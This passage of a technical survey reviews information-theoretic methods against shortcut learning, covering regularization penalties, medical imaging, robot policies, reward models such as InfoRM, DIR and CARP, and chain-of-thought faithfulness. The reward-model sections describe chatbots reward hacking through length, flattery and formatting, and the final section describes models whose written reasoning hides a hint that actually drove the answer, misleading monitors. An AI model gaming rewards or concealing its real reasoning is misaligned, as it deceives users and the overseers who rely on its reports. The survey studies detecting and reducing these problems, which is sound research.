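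Gat and colleagues also added their term to an existing method for VQA-CP that uses a question-only model. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 54.6%. This time the gain came mostly from questions with numerical answers, where accuracy rose from 31.1% to 49.2%. For the dog and cat pictures, they treated the whole picture as one input, so the model had no neglected input to recover. Accuracy still rose from 79.2% to 94.7%, so balancing the inputs can't be the method's only effect.

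### When a penalty suppresses the true feature

More recently, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, found that penalties can increase a model's reliance on a shortcut. They studied penalties on the weights of a linear model, not on mutual information, but the difficulty is similar. They divide the features into known causes C of the target, unknown causes U, and shortcuts S. The designer can't tell U from S, so the simplest penalties apply to both but not to C.

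In one test, the target was 4C₁ − ½C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂ and the shortcut was −½C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂. An L1 penalty grows with the sum of the absolute weights. With the inputs scaled to the same variance, that sum is 1 + 2 = 3 for the unknown causes, U₁ and U₂, and about 2.3 for the shortcut. The model put all the weight on the shortcut and almost none on the unknown causes. When the shortcut depended only on known causes, every penalty worked in the linear model, though not in a small neural network.

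Another experiment varied how strongly the shortcut was correlated with an unknown cause in training, and made the shortcut random in the test data. The table gives the mean squared error on that test data. EYE is a penalty that combines L1 and L2 terms to favour known causes.

| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
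| 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

At the two higher correlations, L2 and EYE were worse than no penalty. The causal-effect penalty, which penalizes each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated effect on the target, appeared clearly best. However, Hong and colleagues set those effects by hand, at 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, so the result shows that a penalty works when someone has already identified the shortcut.

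They also derive conditions for success. Suppose there is one feature of each kind and S = aC + bU, with a and b positive. An L1 penalty on all three weights removes the shortcut if a + b ≤ 1, because one unit of weight on S replaces a units on C and b units on U, so using S doesn't reduce the penalty. Their claim that standardizing the features guarantees a + b = 1 is wrong unless C and U are perfectly correlated. If C and U are independent and contribute equally, a and b are both about 0.71 and add up to about 1.41, so using the shortcut reduces the penalty.

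Hong and colleagues are also wrong that an L2 penalty never increases the weight on a shortcut. Suppose the target equals the true feature, which has a correlation of 0.9 with the shortcut. Without a penalty, the fitted weights are 1 on the true feature and 0 on the shortcut. With an L2 penalty of strength 0.1, they become 0.725 and 0.225, because the penalty is smaller when correlated features share the weight. Their own experiments show the same effect.

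On real data, the outcome depended heavily on the penalty's strength. With coloured digits, the model failed almost completely at a strength of 0.001 but performed well at 0.1. On textual inference with negation words as the shortcut, strengths above 0.01 reduced the weight on the shortcut but also made the predictions worse.

### Separating a disease from a confounder

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several methods on three tasks. The label and the shortcut matched in 95% of the training images, as in the coloured-digit example. The first task was to tell low digits from high ones, with stroke thickness as the shortcut. The second was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The third was to detect deposits called drusen in retinal scans, with an artificial image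 filter as the shortcut.

Except in the adversarial method, the encoder produced four numbers for each picture. Two had to predict the label and two the shortcut, and a penalty discouraged dependence between the pairs. Müller and Berens measured the dependence with MINE, distance correlation or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They also tried rebalancing, which shows the model the rare combinations more often. The table gives results on test data with the correlation reversed. The score is the percent chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50.

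| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Adversary | 96 | 64 | 93 |
| MINE | 98 | 85 | 97 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 |
| MMD | 91 | 49 | 82 |

Distance correlation needed rebalancing to do well, as the worked example suggests. In the original training data, a perfect pair for the label and a perfect pair for the shortcut share 0.714 bits, so the penalty conflicts with the task. Rebalancing removes this conflict. MINE succeeded without rebalancing but was slower, taking 52 minutes to train on X-rays compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

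The scores don't show how the representations differ in content. Müller and Berens trained a new classifier to predict a patient's sex from the two numbers meant to encode the disease in an X-ray. Its accuracy was 85% when the original model had ordinary training, 67% with rebalancing, 54% with distance correlation and rebalancing, and 52% with MINE. They measured this on balanced test data, where disease and sex are unrelated, so a representation can keep information about the disease and still give low accuracy. In the training data the two are correlated, so the same information would help predict sex.

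MMD left the most information about the shortcut behind. On retinal scans, the filter could still be recovered with 88% accuracy, and with 96% after rebalancing. In Müller and Berens's formula, MMD compares the overall distributions of the two pairs of numbers, which are the same when one pair is a copy of the other. The penalty can therefore be near zero even when the pairs depend on each other completely. This seems a simpler explanation than Müller and Berens's suggestion that the measure is sensitive to how the features are distributed.

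None of the methods helped much with digits unless at least 85% of the training pictures matched. At 98%, the best methods raised the score on reversed data by 25 to 30 points for digits and 40 to 50 points for retinal scans.

### Scrubbing task cues from a robot's vision

LangForce tries to strengthen the instruction's influence on a robot policy. In October 2026, *When Listening Becomes Easier* introduced *task scrubbing*, which instead weakens the visual cues that reveal the task. A classifier learns to predict the task from the average of the visual features that enter the language model, and gradient reversal changes those features to make the prediction harder.

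The main simulated test used two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle during training. The researchers then swapped the angles and recorded how often the policy did the instructed task and how often it attempted the one previously filmed from that angle. Each cell gives the rate without scrubbing, then with it, averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | Success, angles swapped | Attempted the wrong task, angles swapped | Success, usual angles |
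|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10%, 73% | 0%, 0% | 62%, 74% |
| MiniVLA | 0%, 26% | 100%, 0% | 50%, 44% |
| π0 | 0%, 48% | 99%, 0% | 70%, 69% |
| π0.5 | 0%, 28% | 100%, 28% | 66%, 45% |

The average for π0.5 hides one failed run, in which the model still attempted the wrong task about 90% of the time. SmolVLA never followed the camera angle, even without scrubbing, though it seldom succeeded when the angles were swapped. Its improvement must therefore come from something other than removing a shortcut.

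The method also worked on a real two-armed robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. In training, the cup's colour and a towel in the background both indicated the side. When these cues were swapped, the method raised the success rate of one version of SmolVLA from 0% to 100%, though with only one training run per condition and 40 trials each.

Scrubbing did not remove the cue. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below during training, but new linear classifiers could still recover the task afterwards. In fairness applications, such leakage defeats the purpose because someone else may exploit it. Here, only this policy's reliance on the cue matters, and the swapped trials test that directly. The paper's explanation is that the visual features keep shifting during training, which makes the instruction a steadier signal to learn from.

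Penalizing the policy's attention to the picture was less reliable. The penalty raised a measure of language's influence on the action above 90% in every model tested, but π0 still attempted the wrong task in 68% of swapped trials.

### What the designer has to know in advance

| Method | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|
| Question-only or hypothesis-only adversary | The part of the input that holds the shortcut, so that a second model can learn from it alone |
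| Learning Not to Learn | A shortcut label for each example, or one computed from it, such as colour |
| Functional entropy | A division of the input into parts, if it has several |
| Causal-effect penalty | An estimate of each feature's effect on the target |
| Separate representations | A shortcut label for each example |
| Rebalancing | A shortcut label for each example, and some examples that break the correlation |
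| Task scrubbing | A task label for each demonstration |

In practice, several of these methods, including the question-only adversary and task scrubbing, also needed examples that break the correlation, because their designers used such examples to choose the penalty's strength. The task-scrubbing paper describes tuning without them as an open problem. A designer who has enough of these examples can also train on them. In Müller and Berens's X-ray test, where such examples made up 5% of the training data, rebalancing alone came within a point of the best method.

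Every method except functional entropy also requires the designer to know which shortcut to look for, or at least where it is. Müller and Berens cite a widely used set of chest X-rays for detecting COVID-19, in which almost all the positive cases came from one source and the negative ones from other hospitals. Models trained on it relied on text markers and image borders that revealed the source. A model prevented from using one of these cues can rely on another.

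## Reward models that must judge the content of a response and its fit to the prompt

Developers train chatbots using a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The prompt is a designated input, because the same response can be right for one prompt and wrong for another. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested how much the prompt affects the scores of QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model. They took prompts, each with a pair of responses, from two of the model's training sets and computed the gap between the two responses' scores. Then they replaced each prompt with others drawn at random from the same data. The gaps stayed centred near their original values.

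This is good evidence that the gaps come mostly from the responses, but weaker evidence that the model ranks responses wrongly. If both responses describe Paris and the new prompt asks for a pasta recipe, neither is useful, and it is reasonable to score the better-written one higher.

Changing the prompt should sometimes reverse a reward model's ranking of two responses. Suppose one response describes Paris in a sentence and the other in 300 words. The long one should score higher if the prompt asks for a detailed description, and the short one if it asks for a single sentence. If the difference in reward between the two hardly depends on the prompt, the model gets one of these cases wrong.

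### Why preference training allows it

Reward models learn from pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer. The usual method, the *Bradley–Terry model*, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the score. Training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss on people's choices. A score gap of zero gives a loss of 1 bit, and a gap of 3 in favour of the chosen response gives a loss of 0.07 bits.

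The loss depends only on the gap between the rewards of the two responses, so anything that widens the gap lowers the loss. Mao and colleagues point out that a data set contains very few of all possible responses, so different examples nearly always have different response pairs. A model can therefore widen every gap in the data without using the prompts.

As with robot policies, the information that the model's choice carries about the prompt, once the responses are known, cannot exceed H(prompt | responses). If both responses describe Paris, the prompt's topic can usually be guessed from them, while the length it asked for is harder to guess. But if each pair of responses appears with only one prompt, the training data contain no example of the right choice for a pair changing with the prompt.

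A model can also lower the loss without judging what the responses say. If people chose the longer response in 80% of pairs, a model can reduce its average loss from 1 bit to 0.722 by always giving the longer one a probability of 0.8. It can use an agreeable tone, bullet points and bold type the same way. A chatbot trained to earn high scores then learns to produce these features whether or not they help the user, which is a form of *reward hacking*.

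### InfoRM: compressing the representation

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put an information bottleneck inside the reward model to filter out whatever has nothing to do with people's preferences. Write X for the prompt and both responses, A for people's choice and Z for the representation. The objective is

maximize I(Z; A) − β · I(Z; X | A)

The penalty is conditional on A, so it appears to charge only for information unrelated to the preference. But Z is computed from X alone, and the chain rule then gives I(Z; X | A) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; A). The objective is therefore the same as

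(1 + β) · I(Z; A) − β · I(Z; X)

This is an ordinary bottleneck with a penalty of β/(1 + β) per bit. Conditioning on the preference changes the size of the penalty but not the kind of information it applies to.

InfoRM is a variational bottleneck with the preference loss as its task loss. The reward model encodes the prompt and one response together into a noisy representation, and a small network computes the score from it.

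Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in a simulation where a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human judges. It labelled the training pairs for smaller reward models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They then used these smaller models to train a chatbot. With an ordinary reward model, the chatbot's score from the small model kept rising while its score from the large one fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. With InfoRM, both scores rose, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

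They also trained 7-billion-parameter chatbots on real human preferences and had GPT-4 compare the results. On prompts that test helpfulness, the InfoRM chatbot won 54.5% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 12.0%. InfoRM still won 49.0% to 19.5% when the ordinary reward model was combined with a KL penalty, a common safeguard that penalizes the chatbot for moving away from its starting word probabilities. On one set of general instructions, InfoRM led a chatbot trained with an average of several reward models by only 30.3% to 29.2%.

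A later test with four chatbots gave a less even picture. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, again compared InfoRM with an ordinary reward model plus the KL penalty:

| Chatbot | Helpfulness prompts, InfoRM won and lost | Harmlessness prompts, InfoRM won and lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4%, 9.9% | 34.9%, 28.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5%, 9.1% | 37.6%, 32.9% |
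| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1%, 14.7% | 29.7%, 37.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1%, 12.1% | 25.1%, 27.3% |

InfoRM did much better on helpfulness, but the KL penalty did about as well or better on harmlessness. The comparison changes both the reward model and the safeguard, so it doesn't isolate the bottleneck's effect.

### Flagging hacked responses by distance

The bottleneck also helped reveal hacked responses. When Miao and colleagues plotted the representations of the trained chatbot's responses, the hacked ones tended to lie far from the responses the chatbot gave before training on rewards. GPT-4 had identified the hacked responses by signs such as excessive caution, straying from the user's request and meaningless repetition.

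The 2024 version measured this with a *cluster separation index*. The index groups the trained chatbot's responses into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response the chatbot gave before training, and adds up the distances weighted by cluster size. In one run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, but it stayed much lower with InfoRM.

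The 2025 version replaces the clusters with the *Mahalanobis distance*:

distance(z) = √[(z − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − m)]

where m is the average representation of the earlier responses and C is their covariance matrix, which records how widely they vary in each direction. If they vary by about 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 counts as half a unit in the wider direction and 5 units in the narrower one.

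If the earlier representations follow a normal distribution, the squared distance has a known distribution. Miao and colleagues flag a response when a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time under that distribution, and they use the share of flagged responses to decide when to stop training. About 1% of responses would be flagged even if the chatbot hadn't changed. They also subtract a multiple of the distance from the reward. For Qwen2.5 on harmlessness prompts, this penalty turned the deficit in the table into a lead of 33.9% to 27.1%.

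The distance measures how unusual a response is, not how bad it is. In tests on four chatbots and 15 sets of prompts, more unusual responses tended to be worse. But the method would miss a flaw that the chatbot had before training, such as a habit of flattering users, and it could penalize a response for being better than anything the original chatbot wrote.

### DIR: removing information about a named attribute

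Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that compression can't be guaranteed to remove a particular bias, because InfoRM's objective doesn't refer to one. The objection is sound in principle. Recording which response is longer takes only 1 bit, and if people chose the longer one in 80% of pairs, that bit provides 0.278 bits of information about their choice. Checking whether a proof is correct may take far more bits for each bit of information it provides about that choice. A bottleneck could therefore remove the evidence about quality and keep the length.

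Their method, DIR, names the attribute to remove, b, such as which response is longer:

maximize I(preference; prompt and responses) − λ · I(preference; b)

They replace the reward for information about the preference with a Barber–Agakov bound, which turns out to be the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Only the penalty is new. To estimate it, they use a chain of two inequalities:

I(preference; b) ≤ I(Z; b) ≤ CLUB estimate of I(Z; b)

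Here Z stands for the reward model's last hidden states for the two responses. The left inequality is the data processing inequality, since the model computes its preference from Z. The right one is the CLUB upper bound, which holds only while the network that predicts b from Z predicts well. For each batch, DIR therefore updates that network first and the reward model afterwards. (The printed loss has the opposite sign and would increase the information. This is presumably a misprint, since a larger λ reduced the bias in the experiments.)

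### Relative labels

Predicting a response's exact token count from the hidden states is hard, so Li and colleagues use a *relative label*, which records only whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. A small classifier network predicts this label from the chosen response's hidden state minus the rejected response's.

Putting the chosen response first has another advantage. The table compares a perfect reward model with one that always favours the longer response, using 100 pairs in which people chose the longer response 80 times. It shows how much information each model's preference gives about which response is longer.

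| Reward model | Responses in random order | Chosen response first |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.278 bits | 0 |
| Always favours the longer response | 1 bit | 0.722 bits |

When the two responses are in random order, the perfect model's choices carry information about length because people's choices do. When the chosen response always comes first, the perfect model always picks the first response, so its choices carry no information about length. The model that follows length picks the second response in the 20 pairs where the chosen response is shorter, so its choices still carry that information. Ordering the pairs this way is equivalent to making the penalty conditional on the correct label, which also worked for the coloured digits. DIR can therefore penalize reliance on length without penalizing correct choices, although it may still remove harmless information about length from the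 hidden states.

### DIR's results

For the length tests, Li and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B on about 80,000 pairs. The chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). Even so, the ordinary model's scores on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, had a correlation of 0.533 with response length. DIR lowered the correlation to 0.468, the lowest of the methods they compared. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, since longer responses can be better.

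They then used each reward model to train a chatbot and tested the chatbots on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. With DIR, a Llama-3.1 chatbot's average score rose from 62.8% to 66.2%, while the other reward models led to averages between 61.4% and 63.9%. About three quarters of DIR's gain came from one set of trivia questions, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. Four of the five other reward models also raised that score by more than 14 points, which means much of the gain is not specific to DIR. Average response length fell from 754 to 679 tokens on a separate set of difficult prompts.

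Raising the penalty strength λ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 47.9% to 64.4%. But it lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 74.9% on the easy pairs, where superficial cues often point to the right response. Accuracy also fell substantially on RewardBench, another set of pairs with known answers.

To test for flattery, they inserted "Yes, you are right." into 40% of the responses in another data set, choosing the preferred response 70% of the time. They then tested the reward models on pairs where only the worse response had the phrase. The ordinary model ranked 82.6% of these pairs correctly, InfoRM 87.2% and DIR 88.6%. InfoRM's compression isn't guaranteed to remove a bias, but here it achieved about three quarters of DIR's improvement without a label for the phrase. When only 20% of the responses had the phrase, InfoRM did better than DIR, at 86.6% against 85.1%.

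InfoRM did worse in the length experiment, where chatbots trained with it scored slightly below the baseline on average. Li and colleagues were comparing InfoRM with their own method, so they may have tuned InfoRM less than their own method.

DIR can penalize several attributes at once, each with its own classifier, but the penalties interfere with each other somewhat. Penalizing flattery alone raised accuracy on the flattery test from 82.6% to 88.6%. Adding a length penalty lowered that accuracy to 84.4%, although the combination had the best overall score on RM-Bench.

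### Penalties that don't use mutual information

Several earlier methods penalize the Pearson correlation between the reward and an unwanted attribute, which detects only linear relationships. Suppose responses of 100, 200 and 300 words are equally common and receive rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The correlation between reward and length is zero, but length determines the reward, and their mutual information is 0.918 bits.

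For a yes/no attribute, zero correlation means that responses with the attribute and responses without it have the same average reward, which is often enough to remove the bias. Li and colleagues tested this by adding a small number of examples that falsely favoured bold type or lists to about 72,000 pairs. The ordinary reward model then favoured bold type over plain text in 89.0% of comparisons and lists in 92.5%. A correlation penalty reduced these figures to 50.5% and 53.0%, and DIR reduced them to 51.2% and 52.0%.

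Leaving out the false examples, about 2% of the data, also removed the bias, but it lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points in all four categories of RewardBench. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to filtering the data. It is hard to see why removing so few misleading examples would lower accuracy that much, and variation between training runs could be part of the reason. If so, DIR's advantage over the correlation penalty in three of the four categories is also less certain.

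Wang, Zhao and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy to make their reward model treat groups of responses alike, aiming for independence from attributes such as length. Li and colleagues argue that this risks giving similar scores to groups that differ in quality.

A designer can also edit a reward model's scores without changing the model. One rule subtracts 0.001 from the score for every token in the response while the chatbot is training. In Li and colleagues' tests, this lowered one chatbot's benchmark average from 62.8% to 61.4% and raised another's from 55.7% to 56.5%. The deduction per token is the same whether the prompt asks for a haiku or an essay, so this kind of editing can't make the score depend more on the prompt.

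### Splitting the reward into prompt-free and prompt-related parts

Mao and colleagues address the prompt directly. They write the score as a sum of two parts:

r(x, y) = related(x, y) + free(y)

The *prompt-free* part depends only on the response, and the *prompt-related* part on both. The gap between two responses splits in the same way. There are endless ways to divide a number into two, so they use mutual information to choose one. They define four random preferences, each with a value of 1 or 0, by applying σ to a gap and drawing at random with the resulting probability:

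- M uses the model's whole gap.
- M̄ uses the model's probability averaged over all the prompts that could have produced these two responses.
- R uses the prompt-related gap.
- F uses the prompt-free gap.

The split has to satisfy two conditions:

I(R; M̄) = 0  and  I(F; M̄) = I(F; M)

The condition on R means that the prompt-related preference carries no information about the model's average choice over prompts. The condition on F means that the prompt-free preference carries no more information about the model's choice for a particular prompt than about its average choice.

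A useless split also satisfies both conditions. If the prompt-related gap is plus infinity for every example and the prompt-free gap is minus infinity, R is always 1 and F is always 0. A constant has no mutual information with anything, so every term is zero. Mao and colleagues exclude this solution by requiring the split with the largest entropy H(R), which is zero when R is constant.

They prove that the best split makes R a fair coin for every pair of responses, when averaged over prompts:

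average over prompts of σ(whole gap − prompt-free gap) = ½

The left side falls steadily as the prompt-free gap rises, so bisection can find the right value without a second reward model.

Suppose the long description of Paris scores 3 points higher than the short one when the prompt asks for detail and 1 point lower when it asks for one sentence. If the prompts are equally likely, the prompt-free gap is 1 point in favour of the long one, because σ(3 − 1) and σ(−1 − 1) average ½. Subtracting this gap leaves a prompt-related gap of +2 for the request for detail and −2 for the request for one sentence.

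The calculation needs plausible prompts for each pair of responses. Mao and colleagues draw them from the data set and weight each by the probability that it would lead to these responses. If the responses are so specific that only one prompt in the data could plausibly have produced them, that prompt receives nearly all the weight, and the equation makes the prompt-free gap equal to the whole gap. The model's scores would then appear not to depend on the prompt, even if they did. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt-free part stays close to the whole score when the prompts show little variety. They also warn that a simple sum may not suit every reward model, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score.

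### Using the split to choose training data

Mao and colleagues don't add a penalty to the loss. They use the prompt-free gap to decide which pairs to train on:

1. Compute the prompt-free gap, chosen response minus rejected, for each pair in a batch.
2. Divide the pairs into those with small gaps and those with large ones, using a threshold that adjusts during training.
3. Update the model only on the pairs with small or negative gaps.
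4. Return the others to the data for later, a limited number of times.

A large prompt-free gap means the model would favour the chosen response for almost any prompt, so training on that pair would strengthen a preference that ignores the prompt. A negative gap means people chose the response that the model usually scores lower. The method resembles rebalancing, since it trains more on examples that contradict the shortcut, but nobody has to identify the shortcut first.

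In one test, people had preferred the longer response in 80% of the training pairs. Choosing the data this way raised the average RewardBench accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model from 50.6% to 55.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so both models were weak.

Another test added altered copies of half the training pairs. Each copy's prompt had an extra sentence asking for a response as long or as short as possible, which reversed which response in the pair was correct. Ordinary training on the mixture gave an average of 46.4%, the new method 51.6%, and ordinary training without the copies 52.0%. Mao and colleagues explain that their method gives priority to the original pairs, which would keep the score close to that of a model trained on those pairs alone. The result therefore doesn't show that the model learned to follow the extra sentence.

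The results were better with larger models. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench for the method, ordinary training, and RRM, which adds constructed examples to the training data.

| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Prioritized data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 70% | 75% |

Mao and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 32 responses from a chatbot. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares responses with those of a reference model and adjusts for length, the chosen responses won 35.8% of the time with ordinary training, 41.1% with RRM and 44.7% with the new method. These gains are substantial, but they don't measure how much the reward models depend on the prompt. Repeating the prompt-swapping test on the trained models would check this more directly.

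### CARP: reconstructing the prompt from the response

A good answer usually reveals what the question was. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, use this idea to measure how well a response fits its prompt. Their method, CARP, trains a decoder to guess the prompt:

1. Collect 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models.
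2. Convert each response into a list of features, of which only the 192 strongest are kept.
3. Train a linear decoder to predict the prompt's internal vector in Llama-3-8B from these features.
4. Score a response by the squared distance between the predicted vector and the real one.

Lu and colleagues call this distance the *semantic alignment score*, although a lower score means a better fit. Using several responses per prompt is meant to cancel out differences in style, so that the decoder learns from what the responses have in common. For a predictor with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, squared error equals the logarithmic loss up to constants, so a lower average score corresponds to a higher Barber–Agakov bound on the information between prompt and response.

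To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues had a language model make good responses longer or more flattering without changing their content. The original had the better score in 87.7% of 300 cases. But between a response people had chosen and one they had rejected, the chosen response had the better score only 48.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the score adds something human labels lack. It also means the score is almost no help in telling which of two genuine responses is better.

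The reward model's loss on each pair becomes

−ln σ(r_c − r_r + k · (s_c − s_r))

where r is the reward, s the alignment score, and c and r mark the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response fits the prompt better, s_c − s_r is negative, and the model has to widen the reward gap to compensate. Lu and colleagues prove that the best solution is the ordinary reward minus k · s. In the ideal case, a designer could therefore get the same result by subtracting k · s from the scores of a finished reward model.

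The value of k, which was 64,000 for the larger model, suggests that in practice the score works more like a filter on the training data than a gentle correction. About 7% of the training pairs had a score difference above 0.005, so differences of 0.001 must be common, and each of these shifts the gap by 64. At that distance from zero, σ is practically 0 or 1. A pair therefore gets the full update if its chosen response fits slightly better, and almost none if it fits slightly worse.

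### CARP's results and the problem of refusals

Lu and colleagues trained reward models on 70,000 pairs. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for those based on Gemma-2-9B.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4% | 63.4% | 89.7% | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| RRM | 97.2% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% | 85.9% |
| CARP | 94.7% | 68.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% |

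CARP leads RRM by less than a point, and Lu and colleagues chose k based on results on the same benchmark. With the smaller Gemma-2-2B, RRM scored 75.5% and CARP 74.5%. Lu and colleagues also had to adapt RRM to a loss that doesn't allow ties.

The tests with rewritten responses measure reliance on shortcuts more directly. Given a longer and a shorter version of the same answer, the ordinary model split 75% to 25% between them, while CARP split almost evenly. In another test, both versions were long but one drifted off topic. The ordinary model chose the on-topic version exactly half the time, and CARP chose it 64.2% of the time. When the models picked the best of eight responses on AlpacaEval 2, CARP's length-adjusted win rate was 49.9%, against 48.3% for the ordinary model.

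Safety is a weak point of the method. A reply that explains how to make a weapon allows the decoder to reconstruct the user's request easily. "I can't help with that" could answer thousands of requests, so the safe response looks off-topic. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the score off for pairs in which the chosen response fits worse than the rejected one by more than 0.005. With a threshold so high that it had little effect, the smaller model's safety accuracy was 65.7%. The 0.005 threshold raised it to 79.1%, still below the ordinary model's 83.2%.

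Refusals also conflict with an assumption in the theory. Lu and colleagues prove that the score mostly ignores style if style is independent of the prompt. In real data, harmful prompts get refusals and mathematical prompts get formulas, so the style of a response partly reveals the prompt.

### Would restating the prompt improve the score?

A response can also make its prompt easy to reconstruct by repeating it. An exact copy contains all the information in the prompt, so with a perfect decoder, a response that began with one would get the best possible score regardless of what followed. The actual decoder is linear and uses only 192 features, and extra text can displace useful ones, which may be why the longer rewrites scored worse. Even so, restating the prompt would probably improve the score because it puts the prompt's own words into the response.

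Lu and colleagues didn't test whether repeating the prompt in a response raises its score. An experimenter could do so by putting the correct prompt in front of some responses and a random prompt in front of others. If only the correct prompt improved the score, training a chatbot on CARP's rewards would encourage it to begin every reply by repeating the question. Lu and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that the score can favour a response that is on topic but false. For example, a reader could infer the question as easily from "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as from the correct answer.

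### What the methods require of the prompt

| Method | What it enforces | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | Less information of every kind in the representation | Nothing beyond the preference data |
| DIR | Less information about a named attribute | A label for the attribute in each pair |
| Prioritized data | More training on pairs that a prompt-free preference gets wrong | Other plausible prompts for each pair |
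| CARP | Higher rewards for responses that reveal the prompt | Several responses to each prompt |

A reward model could judge the accuracy and clarity of a response without ever reading the prompt. InfoRM wouldn't discourage this, because its bottleneck treats the prompt and response as one input. DIR wouldn't penalize it either, unless the model's judgments revealed a named attribute such as length. Under Mao and colleagues' method, the model's whole reward gap between two responses would be prompt-free, so training would concentrate on the pairs it ranks wrongly. Training on those pairs would encourage the model to read the prompt only if ranking them correctly depends on it.

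CARP comes closest to requiring the reward model to use the prompt, because its score for a response changes when the prompt changes. But in training, each response appears only with its own prompt, so the reward model could estimate the score from the response alone by learning that specific, focused responses tend to score well. The test with drifting responses doesn't rule this out, since a reader who hasn't seen the question can often notice that an answer wanders.

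The altered prompts that Mao and colleagues built for training would make a stricter test. Each pair of responses appears once with its original prompt and once with a prompt altered to request a long or short response, which reverses the correct choice. A reward model that ignores the prompt ranks the two responses the same way both times, so it gets exactly half of these cases right, however well it judges the responses.

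## Making an answer depend on the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model then has two inputs for its answer, the question and the chain of thought. The chain of thought is the designated input here, so the question should influence the answer only through the written reasoning.

People monitor models by reading their written reasoning for signs of cheating or other misbehaviour. Suppose a question includes the remark "a professor guessed 14", and the model writes some ordinary arithmetic but answers 14 because of the remark. Someone who reads the arithmetic would not learn why the model chose 14. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites tests in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

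### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define faithful reasoning by the route that information takes. Write Q for the question, C for the reasoning and Y for the model's answer. They require three properties:

- *Sufficiency.* The reasoning settles the answer, so H(Y | C) is low.
- *Completeness.* The question adds nothing once the reasoning is known, so I(Q; Y | C) is close to zero.
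- *Necessity.* Altering the reasoning alters the answer. This takes an intervention, so transcripts alone can't reveal it.

The model can use the professor's guess and still give complete reasoning. For example, it could write "the professor guessed 14, so I'll go with that," which a monitor can act on.

Three imaginary models show how the properties come apart. Each answers yes/no questions, and both answers are equally common.

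- The *decorative* model works out the answer from the question and writes reasoning to match. It would give the same answer whatever the reasoning said.
- The *guessing* model writes that it can't tell, then answers at random. If someone replaced its reasoning with an argument for "yes", it would answer "yes".
- The *hint-following* model answers as its reasoning concludes, except on 10% of questions, where a hint that it never mentions overrides the reasoning.

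| Model | H(Y \| C) | I(Q; Y \| C) | Altering the reasoning alters the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decorative | 0 bits | 0 bits | no |
| Guessing | 1 bit | 0 bits | yes |
| Hint-following | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits | usually |

The decorative model's reasoning is sufficient and complete but not necessary. The guessing model's is complete and necessary but not sufficient, and the hint-following model's is necessary but not complete. By these definitions, reasoning can't be sufficient without being complete, because I(Q; Y | C) never exceeds H(Y | C), although Jia and colleagues call the properties logically independent. Their measurements can still show sufficiency without completeness, because they measure sufficiency by how certain a second language model is of the answer after reading only the reasoning. The second model could be certain of every answer from the hint-following model and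 still be wrong about 10% of them.

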